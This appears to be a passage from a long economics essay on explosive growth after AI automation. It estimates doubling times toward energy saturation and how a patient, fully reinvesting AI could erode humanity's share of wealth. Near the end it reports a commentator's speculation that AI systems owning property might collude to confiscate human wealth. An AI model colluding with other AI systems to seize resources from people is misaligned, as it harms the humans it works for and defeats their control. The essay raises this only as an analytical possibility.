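But energy is unlikely to earn nothing when all production depends on it and nobody can get more. If it were almost free, somebody could buy the whole supply and charge everyone else for access, so buyers would bid up its price long before then. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell supposes that natural resources would eventually earn all income, which would put humanity's share close to 50%. If energy earned only half of all income, humans who kept their half of the swarm would still receive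 at least a quarter, however much the AI invested in designs.

So reinvestment can increase an owner's share of wealth after energy use stops growing, but only to the extent that income goes to the owners of designs rather than the owners of energy. Expiring patents and rivals who copy designs would reduce this advantage further. Energy is therefore the better measure for calculating how shares erode. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) gives another reason to use it. The paper argues that with extreme technological knowledge, people could use energy to overcome other shortages, so energy would be the only resource limit and could serve as a common unit of value.

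The choice also depends on why someone cares about the human share. Christiano and Dai were asking how much of the universe would end up serving human purposes, so the relevant measure is how much energy and matter humans control. Someone who mainly wants people to live well might be content with Caplan's virtual worlds running on two millionths of the Sun's output, which is about 45 million times the energy humanity uses today. They would need to worry only if a share that small left people unable to protect it.

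### The range for each count

The lower figure for energy assumes that people capture 1% of the Sun's power, and the upper figure assumes they capture all of it. For output, the lower figure adds the 1.1 doublings from the motor example, and the upper figure adds the 19 doublings at Landauer's minimum.

| What doubles | Doublings from today | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use in the solar system | 38 to 44 | Machines can build and launch a swarm without overheating their equipment |
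| Output, including gains in energy efficiency | 39 to 63 | At the high end, nearly everything people buy is computation, and computers work at a limit where real ones would make constant errors |
| Market value, limited only by the number of atoms | 63 to 214 | Someone can say how much value an atom supports, and energy doesn't run out first |

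## How fast the doublings could pass

At its 2025 growth rate of 1.7%, world energy supply takes 41 years to double, so the Earth's six to nine doublings would take 250 to 370 years. Most forecasts of much faster growth depend on machines taking over the work people now do in mines, factories and offices.

A country that doubled its number of factories today would have nobody to staff the new ones. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives this as the reason Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If factories could also build their own workers, a new factory would be worth as much as the last one, and it would pay to reinvest far more. Growth would then depend on how quickly the machines could copy themselves.

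In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that artificial workers would be cheap. If a mass-produced humanoid robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock, it pays for itself in six weeks. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the building and cooling, replaces about 130 workers, based on a rough estimate of the brain's computing power. If each worker costs $70,000 a year, the server pays for itself in about two and a half weeks, though Binder gives one week.

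### How quickly machines can copy themselves

The maximum reinvestment rate is the fastest rate at which an economy's capital could reproduce itself if nobody consumed anything. Binder calculates it from the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from every other. He combines them with data on equipment and buildings to make three matrices. Matrix A contains the amount of each good that an industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. Matrix K contains the amount it has to hold as capital, such as the lathes in a car plant, and matrix D contains how much of that capital wears out each year.

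Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. If people consume nothing and the economy doesn't trade, whatever remains after materials and repairs becomes new capital. When every industry grows at the same rate g, this means:

(I − A − D) x = g K x

The left side is the surplus of each good (I is the identity matrix), and the right side is the new capital that growth requires.

With a single good, the growth rate can be found by simple division. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of capital and requires a capital stock of 80 cents. That leaves 50 cents to add to the 80 cents of capital, so the economy grows at 0.625 a year and doubles every 1.1 years.

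With 398 goods the equation has many solutions, but by the Perron-Frobenius theorem only one has positive output in every industry. Its growth rate is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of (I − A − D)⁻¹K, and its x is the mix of industries that can sustain that rate. In this mix, construction makes up 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% in today's economy, and machinery makes up 17%, compared with 1.1%.

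Binder then adds two industries, robots and computing, which every other industry has to pay for in proportion to the labour it used before. The table shows the annual growth rate as he adds costs one by one, with the doubling time in years in brackets.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Factories keep their present hours | Factories run day and night, with normal downtime | Factories never stop |
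|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 (1.1) | 0.85 (0.8) | 1.38 (0.5) |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.79 (0.9) | 1.26 (0.55) |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.51 (1.4) | 0.70 (1.0) | 1.20 (0.6) |
| Equipment waits a month before it is useful, buildings six months | 0.45 (1.5) | 0.59 (1.2) | 0.95 (0.7) |
| Owners consume part of the output | 0.23 (3.0) | 0.32 (2.2) | 0.57 (1.2) |

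Binder expects a robot economy to run somewhere between day and night and without ever stopping. If its owners reinvest everything, it doubles in 1.2 years to nine months. If they follow the Ramsey rule with his parameters, it doubles in 2.2 to 1.2 years. A patient AI that earned the average return would double its wealth at the full-reinvestment pace. The whole economy would at first double at closer to the Ramsey pace, because humans would still own most of it.

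Waiting times matter more when growth is fast, because a factory under construction ties up capital that could have been producing more capital elsewhere. In the one-good example, a half-year wait before new capital becomes useful reduces growth from 0.625 to about 0.49 a year, so the doubling time rises from 1.1 to 1.4 years. The same wait would have little effect at ordinary growth rates.

The result doesn't depend much on using American data. With coarser tables for 16 countries, Binder finds rates from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, and 0.54 for the United States. (He also calculated rates for Britain and Ireland but distrusts the data.)

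In Binder's own calculation, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts the day-and-night growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, so each doubling takes 1.5 years instead of 0.9. The economy would still grow explosively, but the price of artificial labour matters more than he suggests in his later article, where he writes that such an increase would not affect growth significantly.

The source of energy makes a similar difference. At the prices expected for 2030, an economy powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 a year before accounting for construction delays. If delays cut this by the same proportion as in the table, doublings would take about 1.8 years. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. So for an economy that avoids fossil fuels and keeps today's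 methods, a doubling time of about two years seems more realistic than one year.

### The first doubling

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Ours has too many shops and too few machine-tool makers. In the next part of his series, Binder first estimates the delay with a simple model in which investors put a fraction i of GDP into a fully automated sector each year, and the sector reinvests all its own output. If it needs k dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output, it becomes as large as the existing economy after this many years:

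(1/g) × ln(1 + g × k/i)

The United States invests about 13% of GDP in buildings and equipment. If all of that went into the automated sector, output would double in about five years, compared with about twelve if only 0.1% of GDP did. Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only about seven years because most of the sector's growth comes from its own output. A single large company or a small country could therefore start the process without others' agreement, if it could buy what it needed.

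Binder's fuller model tracks 71 industries and keeps American consumption from falling below today's level. Energy is the slowest important industry to expand, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. With factories running day and night and no construction delays, energy output doubles in 2.4 years, again by 3.8 years and a third time by 4.9 years. At present working hours, the three doublings take 7.7 years. If people save half of output and new capital takes half a year to become useful, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

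Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up this transition, because the makers of machines can't expand any faster. An AI that tried to reinvest everything during these years would partly bid up the price of machines. That would benefit the existing owners of the machine makers, who at the start would mostly be people. This advantage would fade once the economy had the right mix of industries.

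All these figures start from the day machines can do the work, and nobody knows when that will be. Binder mentions 2030 and 2050 as possible dates for AI that can replace human workers, and argues that a few years of slow adoption matter little compared with that uncertainty.

### Production without people

Binder's table assumes that robots work in the same factories, with the same methods, as people did in 2017. That leaves a lot of room for improvement; an automated mine, for example, needs no canteen, payroll department or drivers' cabs. In a later part of the series, he removes everything that exists only because people are present, mainly offices, which raises the maximum reinvestment rate from about 0.68 to 0.88 a year.

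Cheaper equipment helps too. A machine built to last 30 years makes sense when interest rates are 5%, but in an economy that doubles every year, nearly all its working life comes after the economy has become many times larger. It is better to build something flimsy now and use the savings to build more machines. (As with solar panels, this stops being true near saturation.)

Older production methods can also allow faster growth. The maximum reinvestment rate of American industry has more than halved since 1947 because manufacturers have replaced workers with expensive machines. If robot labour is cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers may be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and far more capital. When Binder lets each industry choose among methods from five different years and adds the other improvements, the rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8 a year. His central range is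 1 to 2, which means doublings every four to eight months. The gain from removing offices is the most certain, while the gain from flimsier machines depends on engineering questions that he could answer only roughly.

Better technology could go further, and energy provides one way to estimate how much. A solar panel can't help build more panels until it has delivered the energy that went into making it. If this takes P years, energy supply can't grow faster than 1/P a year. Binder estimates that his short-lived panels, with storage and 1,000-kilometre power lines, would pay back their energy in 10.4 days. The factories that build them need energy too, and this weighs more when growth is fast, because each factory has had less time to spread its energy cost over what it makes. With g as the growth rate per day, he gets:

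10.4 g + 154 g² = 1

The second term covers the factories. The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days, which manufacturing delays raise to 16 days. Across several designs and assumptions about transport, the fastest possible doubling takes between about ten days and a month.

This limits the growth of energy supply and is not a forecast for the whole economy. In Binder's model, which assumes existing methods and leaves out human needs, making energy free raises the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains than solar panels, and he does not claim to know how fast they could reproduce.

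### When each doubling is faster than the last

If technology improves as the economy grows, doublings get shorter. Suppose the first takes T1 years and each later one takes a fraction q of the time of the one before. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is less than:

T1 × (1 + q + q² + …) = T1/(1 − q)

If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before (q = 0.5), all the doublings fit into two years. Without acceleration, nine doublings take nine years and 44 take 44 years.

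Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates how quickly robot production would accelerate. If robots become twice as easy to make, their population grows twice as fast. Based on the learning curves of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become twice as easy to make after one to five doublings of their number, and after three if robots improve at the same pace as the economy overall. The table applies these figures to the whole economy and assumes the first doubling takes one year.

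| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | q | Upper limit on the total time | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 years | 17 hours |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.8 years | 6.5 weeks |
| 5 | 0.87 | 7.7 years | 3.4 months |

In the middle row, half of the total time passes during the first three doublings. The first row breaks Binder's energy limit well before the tenth doubling. Once doublings reach a minimum length, they stop getting shorter, and each further doubling adds to the total time. So T1/(1 − q) is a good guide to the first several doublings but not to an expansion of dozens.

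Forethought arrives at doubling times of days or even hours because it counts doublings of the robot population rather than of the whole economy. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and Forethought estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion. Reaching that number would take 30 doublings, during which robots could become much cheaper. The same sunlight is about 10,000 TW, only nine doublings above today's energy use. Much of the learning that makes robots cheaper would therefore happen while they were still a tiny part of the economy. Forethought warns that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and limit the overall pace.

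They also expect physical output to rise before robots arrive in large numbers. AI systems could watch people work through cameras and headsets, give them advice and reorganise whole factories. This, together with office workers moving into manual jobs, might raise output about tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. Since the gain comes from using existing people and machines better, it would not by itself change anyone's share of wealth.

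The next stage is fully automated factories, for which the paper checks Binder's approach with a simpler calculation. American manufacturers produce about half the value of their physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year. The paper's main text gives a doubling time of about a year for the first robots, though an appendix ends with "a few years". In the last stage, very small machines might double in days or weeks, by analogy with populations of fruit flies, which can double in days, and rats, which take about six weeks.

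Economists usually attribute accelerating growth to ideas, because thousands of firms can use a new alloy at once, while only one can use a particular furnace. As Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains, doubling all machines and workers should double output even without new ideas, and the ideas of the extra researchers make it more than double. Davidson's 2021 report and *Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Erdil and Besiroglu, both build on models of this kind. When AI can do every job, labor becomes a form of capital, so output depends only on machines and ideas.

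Suppose that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by 25%, or a factor of 2^0.32, a figure Erdil and Besiroglu take from data on past research. If doubling all machines, including AI workers, directly raises output by a factor of 2^0.68, the two effects together double output and growth stays steady. An exponent above 0.68 makes growth accelerate. If doubling the machines directly doubles output, the growth rate doubles after about three doublings, once the added research has had time to raise productivity. This agrees well with the middle row of the table, although the two estimates come from different evidence.

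In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy where research in one field helps research in others and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these effects outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simulation, output goes to infinity within six years even though AI automates only 5% of the work outside software research, which it automates fully. Output also goes to infinity in finite time in the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), because data and capital speed up each other's accumulation. Accumulating either alone produces only finite growth.

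No real economy reaches infinite output, so these models can show only that growth would keep accelerating until something they leave out, such as heat or the supply of sunlight, stopped it.

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes two million years of world output as periods of roughly steady growth based on hunting, farming and industry. Each period grew about a hundred times faster than the last and multiplied output by a few hundred, or around eight doublings. Hanson took this as weak evidence that a new period might begin within a century, with doublings measured in days. Two transitions are very little to extrapolate from, but his figure is close to Binder's energy limit.

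### Weak links

The usual reason economists expect much slower growth is that production needs many different tasks, and the ones that remain hard hold back the rest. Suppose that every product requires all tasks in fixed proportions and that AI does for free the tasks that now take up a fraction s of all labour. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output can rise by this factor and no further:

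1/(1 − s)

Automating a fifth of all labour raises output by 25%, and automating half doubles it. Binder uses the same reasoning to defend fast growth. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated the last task. But twentyfold growth is only 4.3 doublings, and nine would require machines to do 99.8% of the work. Real producers can substitute some tasks for others, so the limit is less strict, but the calculation shows why almost complete automation is so different from complete automation.

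Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti develop the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, with a model based on more than four decades of economic data. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that they find output might be 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. *Data-Driven Automation* notes that Jones and Tonetti also find a singularity if new ideas make capital sufficiently more productive, so they differ from the optimists mainly about the date.

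Coey thinks the model is a reasonable account of past automation but a weak guide to AI. The model treats all ideas as one stock that helps every task, but companies would have a huge incentive to direct research at the tasks holding them back. It also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI systems that improve their successors. The parameters fitted to the past may also change if AI makes scientists better at finding and combining earlier work. These are good objections, but Coey concedes that he has no alternative model that accounts for them.

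Sometimes an economy gets around a weak link instead of improving it. Before 1750, growth in Europe depended heavily on land, which supplied food, animal feed and firewood. Population and capital grew rapidly after that, which should have made land much more expensive, yet rents hardly rose. *Explosive growth from substitution* attributes this to steam power and coal, which took over much of what land had provided. This shows that substitution can remove even a very old constraint, but doublings every year would require substitutes to turn up within months, and the example doesn't show that they would.

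If weak links persist, wages would keep rising with output and protect the human share, however much people save. But most of the conditions that make doublings fast also remove this protection.

Daron Acemoglu's forecast of less than 2% over ten years comes from a simpler calculation. He multiplies the fraction of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on them. If AI affected 5% of tasks and made them 15% cheaper, for example, productivity would rise by 0.75%. The method works well for modest changes, but the answer depends entirely on those two fractions. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect froze AI's abilities at their 2023 level. Binder's own calculation assumes instead that machines can do everything, so the two results hardly contradict each other.

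### Ideas, customers and chips

Samuel Hammond expects AI to speed up growth a lot but doubts that it could sustain 30% a year. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he argues that explosive growth follows almost automatically from the assumptions of the models that predict it. If doubling the inputs yields slightly less than double the output, growth fades, and if it yields slightly more, growth accelerates toward infinity. He doubts anyone can know which will be true of a future economy, and cites research by Bloom and colleagues finding that the productivity of American research halves every 13 years. More AI researchers could make up for this at first, but he expects each addition to achieve less than the last.

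This is a serious objection to acceleration, but it is weaker against Binder's doublings, which require no new ideas once machines can do the work. Copying a factory along with its robots, power supply and suppliers should roughly double output, as long as there is room and raw material for another copy.

Hammond also asks who would buy the output. He argues that if owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the world would fill with the equivalent of empty Chinese housing developments. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised the same doubt and asked who is "buying a car every other day". Other readers answered that states might want unlimited weapons, and that someone might want to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion.

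Those answers are convincing, because satiation would limit total growth only if every large owner were satiated. An AI with long-term goals would still have a use for more energy and machines.

Semiconductors are a more concrete obstacle. In the discussion under Binder's first article, one reader argued that it would be difficult to double production of advanced chips every year with today's technology, and that this could hold back everything else. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry can compensate for long delivery times. The reader still doubted that much higher spending would be enough to expand such a complicated industry quickly, and thought the problem might appear only at the fourth doubling. Another reader suggested that it would be hard to multiply the machines that print the most advanced chips,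 but not hard to multiply older kinds of chip.

Someone with more than three years' experience of introducing AI in chip factories estimates much slower growth. According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, chip output would grow by 8.4% to 9.1% a year instead of 7% even if humanoid robots arrived tomorrow. Output of advanced chips would grow by up to 18.2% instead of 14%, which still means a doubling time of more than four years. These figures cover only the next two or three years, and the essay calls the central one "ultimately a guess". Binder's first doubling of energy takes about four years, so the two views conflict less than they seem to over that period, though they conflict completely about the years after it.

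How much this matters depends on how many chips each artificial worker needs, and Binder's plausible range for the brain's computing power spans four orders of magnitude. If each worker needed 100 times as much computing power as he assumes, a server would replace about one person and take nearly five years to pay for itself. The economy then couldn't double every year until chips or AI systems became much more efficient. Binder acknowledges that very inefficient AI would slow growth, but he expects the cost of running it to keep falling.

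When Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, he remarked that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because the input-output tables don't show whether AI will be able to run a mine, whether governments will allow it to, or whether anyone will want the result. Binder's claim depends on full automation, which is a very demanding condition, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* grants that economists who predict slow growth may be right that it won't happen.

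### What has sped up so far

As of 2026, software is clearly accelerating, but there is little sign that the physical economy is. The chip figures come from the chip-factory engineer's essay, the robot figure from Forethought, and the algorithm figure from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

| What is growing | Recent pace | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
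| World energy supply | 1.7% in 2025 | 41 years |
| All chips | 7% a year | 10 years |
| Robots in use | Most recent doubling | 6 years |
| Advanced chips | 14% a year | 5.3 years |
| Efficiency of AI training | 700-fold from 2019 to 2026 | 9 months |

The last row shows how much the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has fallen. Progress on larger models may have been faster or slower.

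Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research could keep accelerating without more researchers or computer chips. Better algorithms can make the next discovery easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable AI, which can then help with the research. The paper measures each effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when algorithms become 1% better. If the two elasticities add up to more than 1, progress accelerates by itself. If the sum is below 1, a burst of progress fades unless people add more researchers or chips.

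In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first effect alone is well below 1, so AI's help with research has to make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for the feedback to sustain itself, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. That is too little, but the feedback has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

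The 9% is a rough figure because engineers may misjudge how much faster they work, and because faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount if experiments still have to wait for available computers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a reason to be cautious about the threshold too. The usual models use past growth to predict whether the feedback will explode, but a million AI researchers working at once may achieve much less than the same amount of research spread over a longer time.

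Even below the threshold, AI progress need not slow down now, because companies are still adding chips and staff. Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee an industrial boom. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as finding better training algorithms, from the broad ones that most jobs require. AI might improve very quickly at the narrow ones while output elsewhere hardly changed. Binder's yearly doublings could also begin without AI research ever having accelerated by itself, if ordinary progress eventually produced machines that could do all physical work.

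Such a boom would show up late in energy statistics. In Binder's model of the transition, production of machinery and metals doubles within months, while energy supply takes years to double. Sudden growth in orders for machine tools and industrial robots would be an earlier warning.

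## What a shorter period before saturation changes

The erosion window is the calendar time between the start of fast growth and saturation. It equals the number of remaining doublings multiplied by the time each one takes. The table uses three counts of doublings for the whole economy. The Earth's heat balance allows about nine doublings of energy use if people are to keep living here. After 13, energy use would match all the sunlight that reaches the planet, and after 44, the Sun's entire output.

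| Pace of the whole economy | 9 doublings | 13 doublings | 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% growth a year | 211 years | 305 years | 1,032 years |
| Doubles every 2.2 years | 20 years | 29 years | 97 years |
| Doubles every 1.2 years | 11 years | 16 years | 53 years |
| Doubles every month | 9 months | 1.1 years | 3.7 years |

Binder estimates that a robot economy would double every 1.2 years if its owners reinvested everything, and every 2.2 years if they also consumed. Every row assumes a constant pace, which makes the periods in the fast rows too short. In Binder's model of the transition, the first doubling of energy output alone takes 2.4 to 4.3 years. The 3.7 years in the last cell is not a realistic forecast, because it is less than the five years that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for one batch of solar collectors to start working.

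*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, written for the 2026 International System Dynamics Conference, applies the same arithmetic to electricity. According to its abstract, the time until a resource runs out is inversely proportional to the growth rate of demand. The abstract suggests that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year, which would shorten "multi-millennial expansion timelines" to decades.

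The rule is right, but it doesn't support such a large reduction. Growth five times as fast cuts the period before saturation to about a fifth. If all energy use grew by 15% a year, it would match the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 64 years instead of 305, but matching the Sun's output would still take 218 years. Electricity is also only part of energy use, and some of its growth would replace fuel. The abstract has better grounds for dismissing uncertainty about the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium, because finding twice as much of a fuel allows roughly one more doubling, which takes five years at 15%.

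### The human share at saturation

The next table combines these counts with the spending rules from earlier sections. In it, humans start with 99% of all wealth and the AI reinvests everything.

| What humans consume | Human share after 9 doublings | After 13 | After 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of income | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% of income | 98% | 97% | 77% |
| 26% of income | 92% | 82% | 1% |
| 50% of income | 35% | 10% | 0.0002% |
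| 3% of wealth a year, with 3% growth | 15% | 1% | Almost nothing |
| 3% of wealth a year, doubling every 1.2 years | 98.6% | 98.4% | 95% |
| 3% of wealth a year, doubling every month | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The first four rows are the same however fast the economy grows. People who consume a quarter of their income, as the Ramsey rule implies at high returns if eta is 1.35, keep most of the wealth if growth stops at Earth's limits, but lose nearly all of it if growth continues to the solar system's limits. The results in the last three rows depend almost entirely on how fast the economy grows.

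Energy use stands in for wealth here. If owners have to pay for inventions that get more output from each joule, wealth doubles more often than energy use, and the human share falls further than the table shows.

The last two rows also make people's share look safer than it is. If people spend 3% of their wealth each year and the AI spends nothing, people's wealth falls from 99 times the AI's to equal to it in 153 years, whatever the growth rate. Fast growth ends long before then. After saturation, the AI would bid up the price of the solar collectors that humans own until 3% of a collector's value exceeded its annual income. People who kept spending 3% would then have to sell collectors, so they would need to limit their spending to their income.

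### The last doublings take longest

Growth probably won't continue at full speed and then stop overnight. The best sites for solar panels go first, and later ones yield less for the same effort. A logistic curve is a simple way to represent this. If K is the size of the economy, M is its ceiling and g is its growth rate when it is far below the ceiling:

growth of K per year = g × K × (1 − K/M)

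The economy grows at half its original rate when it reaches half the ceiling, and at a hundredth of its original rate when it reaches 99%. Going from an eighth of the ceiling to a quarter takes 1.2 of the original doubling times, going from a quarter to half takes 1.6, and going from half to 99%, which is not quite a full doubling, takes 6.6.

If an economy has thirteen doublings left and starts out doubling every 1.2 years, the window lengthens from 16 years to about 24. If it starts out growing at 3% a year instead, the window lengthens from 305 years to 460. The delay is the same number of doubling times whether thirteen or 44 doublings remain, so it matters proportionally less for the solar system, where 44 remain.

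People who consume a fraction of their income are hardly affected. The return falls in the same proportion for them and for the AI, so they lose no more share during the slow last doubling than during any other. People who spend 3% of their wealth a year keep losing share until the economy reaches saturation, so they lose more the longer that takes. If the economy initially doubles every 1.2 years, they end up with 98.0% instead of 98.4% after thirteen doublings. At 3% growth, their 1% shrinks to 0.01%.

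Saving habits might change before the economy reaches its ceiling. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that savers stop accumulating when the return after depreciation no longer compensates them for waiting, and he puts that threshold at 3% to 5% a year. On the logistic curve with an initial doubling time of 1.2 years, the return falls to 5% when the economy reaches 91% of its ceiling and to 3% at 95%. Humans who stopped accumulating at those returns would leave the last 5% to 9% of the resources to an AI that accepts lower returns. That loss is modest as long as they don't also start selling what they have.

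The logistic curve is a guess about the shape of the slowdown. If every unused site were as good as those already in use, growth could stay fast until the sites ran out. A legal limit on waste heat could also stop growth abruptly.

### Less time to correct a mistake

With a shorter period before saturation, a bad spending rule costs the same per doubling but more per year. Someone who consumes half their income for one year falls 1.5% behind the AI at 3% growth, but 25% behind if wealth can double every 1.2 years. They can't catch up by saving later, because the AI already saves everything.

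Suppose people consume half their income and nobody worries until the human share has fallen to 90%. By then the economy has doubled 3.6 times, and the share will fall to half after four more doublings. At 3% growth, people have 94 years to respond. If the economy doubles every 1.2 years, they have less than five years, about one parliamentary term. If it doubles every month, they have four months, and many legislatures would struggle to pass a contested tax in that time.

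Collecting evidence also takes time. Economists learned how rich and poor households save from Norwegian records covering eleven years. An economy that doubles every 1.2 years would double about nine times in that period, so the Earth would be close to its heat limit by the time economists had comparable data on saving during the boom.

Accounting errors also become more costly. Albrecht stresses that rapid progress makes last year's equipment obsolete, and *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year. If an owner's machines earn 88% of their value a year before this loss, they earn 58% after it. An owner who treats the whole 88% as income and consumes half of it has consumed three quarters of their real income. If all humans made this mistake, they would own less than 3% of all wealth after nine doublings of the economy, instead of 35%.

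### Waiting until growth ends

One large advantage of a shorter period is that humans would have to give up much less to keep their share of wealth. At 3% growth, thirteen doublings would take about three centuries, and people who matched a patient AI's saving over that time would be doing so mostly for the benefit of those not yet born. If the economy doubled every 1.2 years, thirteen doublings would take 16 years, and most of the people who saved would live to enjoy the result.

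Humans wouldn't have to live badly during the boom to keep most of the wealth. Suppose they start with 99 units of wealth and consume 10 in the first year, and their consumption then grows continuously at 20% a year. After 16 years they consume over 20 times as much as at the start. Because the return on wealth is so high, about 26 of their original units are enough to pay for all this consumption. The other 73 grow as fast as the AI's wealth, so humans still own 98.6% of the total. If they had instead consumed half their income, they would have lived far more lavishly during the boom but owned about a tenth of everything at the end.

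Faster growth also makes waiting less risky. If owners face a 10% chance each year of losing everything to war or confiscation, their chance of keeping their property through a 16-year window is about 19%. A unit invested throughout would grow to 8,192 if it survived, so its expected value is about 1,600. At 3% growth, the same increase would take 305 years, and almost nobody's property would survive that long at the same yearly risk. Even with fast growth, someone who would get little extra happiness from their thousandth unit may reasonably prefer to spend the original unit now.

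Carl Shulman made the most optimistic version of this argument in *Spreading happiness to the stars* (2012). He imagined two neighbouring civilisations expanding into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich and happy lives, whereas the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can spread just as fast as the Locusts, because they can put off using resources for happiness, which would slow them down, until there is nowhere left to go.

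Their only unavoidable disadvantage is having to carry instructions for what to do later. A self-replicating probe already has to carry an AI, maps of the sky and a vast amount of engineering knowledge. Shulman thought a few more instructions might slow it by a trillionth, which would put the Eudaimonians a hundredth of a light year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years. In an infinite universe even that delay would eventually be fatal, but the expansion of our universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race ends before the delay matters. He also expected digital error correction to keep the probes' goals from changing on the way.

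This is the same reasoning as for a small d over a limited number of doublings. It works well for agents who can choose their successors' goals, but less well for people. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson accepted the argument for civilisations patient enough to compete first and spend later, but noted that it requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. People who wanted to keep their share of a boom on Earth would have to be that patient themselves or hand their savings to something that was.

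Another commenter doubted that any plan to postpone consumption would work, because saturation ends the race only if owners can defend what they have. If attackers have the advantage, anyone who starts spending on happiness becomes easier to rob, so everyone has to keep putting their income into weapons and the right time to consume never comes.

### When capital does all the work

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, published by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in December 2025, is mainly concerned with inequality between people. They measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest recorded national figure for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think income inequality might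 settle at about 0.95 if capital earned all income and everyone saved equally. Differences in saving would push it towards 1.

Patience has not had this effect so far partly because fortunes pass to heirs who spend them. In a conversation with Patel in June 2026, the economist Alex Imas objected that rich industrialists wanted admiration and built libraries. Patel answered that they did so because they were going to die. Trammell added that people with an endless appetite for wealth already exist, but squandering heirs and generous foundations have kept them from taking over the economy. A period of 16 years is shorter than a generation, so it would remove much of that protection even if lifespans did not increase.

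Albrecht doubts that capital will ever earn all income. He argues that unless machines replace workers perfectly, this would require the return on capital to stay above savers' threshold forever, however much capital accumulates, and that any shortage of land could prevent it. But even if capital did nearly all the work for only thirteen doublings before hitting these limits, people who consumed half their income would lose most of their share of wealth.

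In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but considers the premises absurd. The premises are that humans remain the main owners, courts protect property on any scale, and governments can still tax owners far more capable than themselves. If AI systems could own property, thezvi expects that they would end up with all of it, and that they might agree among themselves to confiscate humans' wealth if humans lost it too slowly.

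A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay made a related argument, that rapid change creates new kinds of capital and AI systems will be the first to identify which ones to buy. If humans reinvested everything but earned nine tenths of the AI's return, d would be 0.1 and they would still own 97% of wealth after thirteen doublings. Their share would fall to 10% only if they earned about half the AI's return. AI systems' better investing is therefore unlikely by itself to leave humans with nothing on Earth, though confiscation could do so in a day.

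thezvi also asks why it should matter that someone else owns the Andromeda galaxy if everyone is rich and nobody ages. People who consumed half their income would indeed be over 800 times richer after thirteen doublings, despite owning only a tenth of everything. But thezvi grants that great wealth turns into power, and a minority owner's comfort would then depend on what the majority owner chose to do.

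### A promise to save

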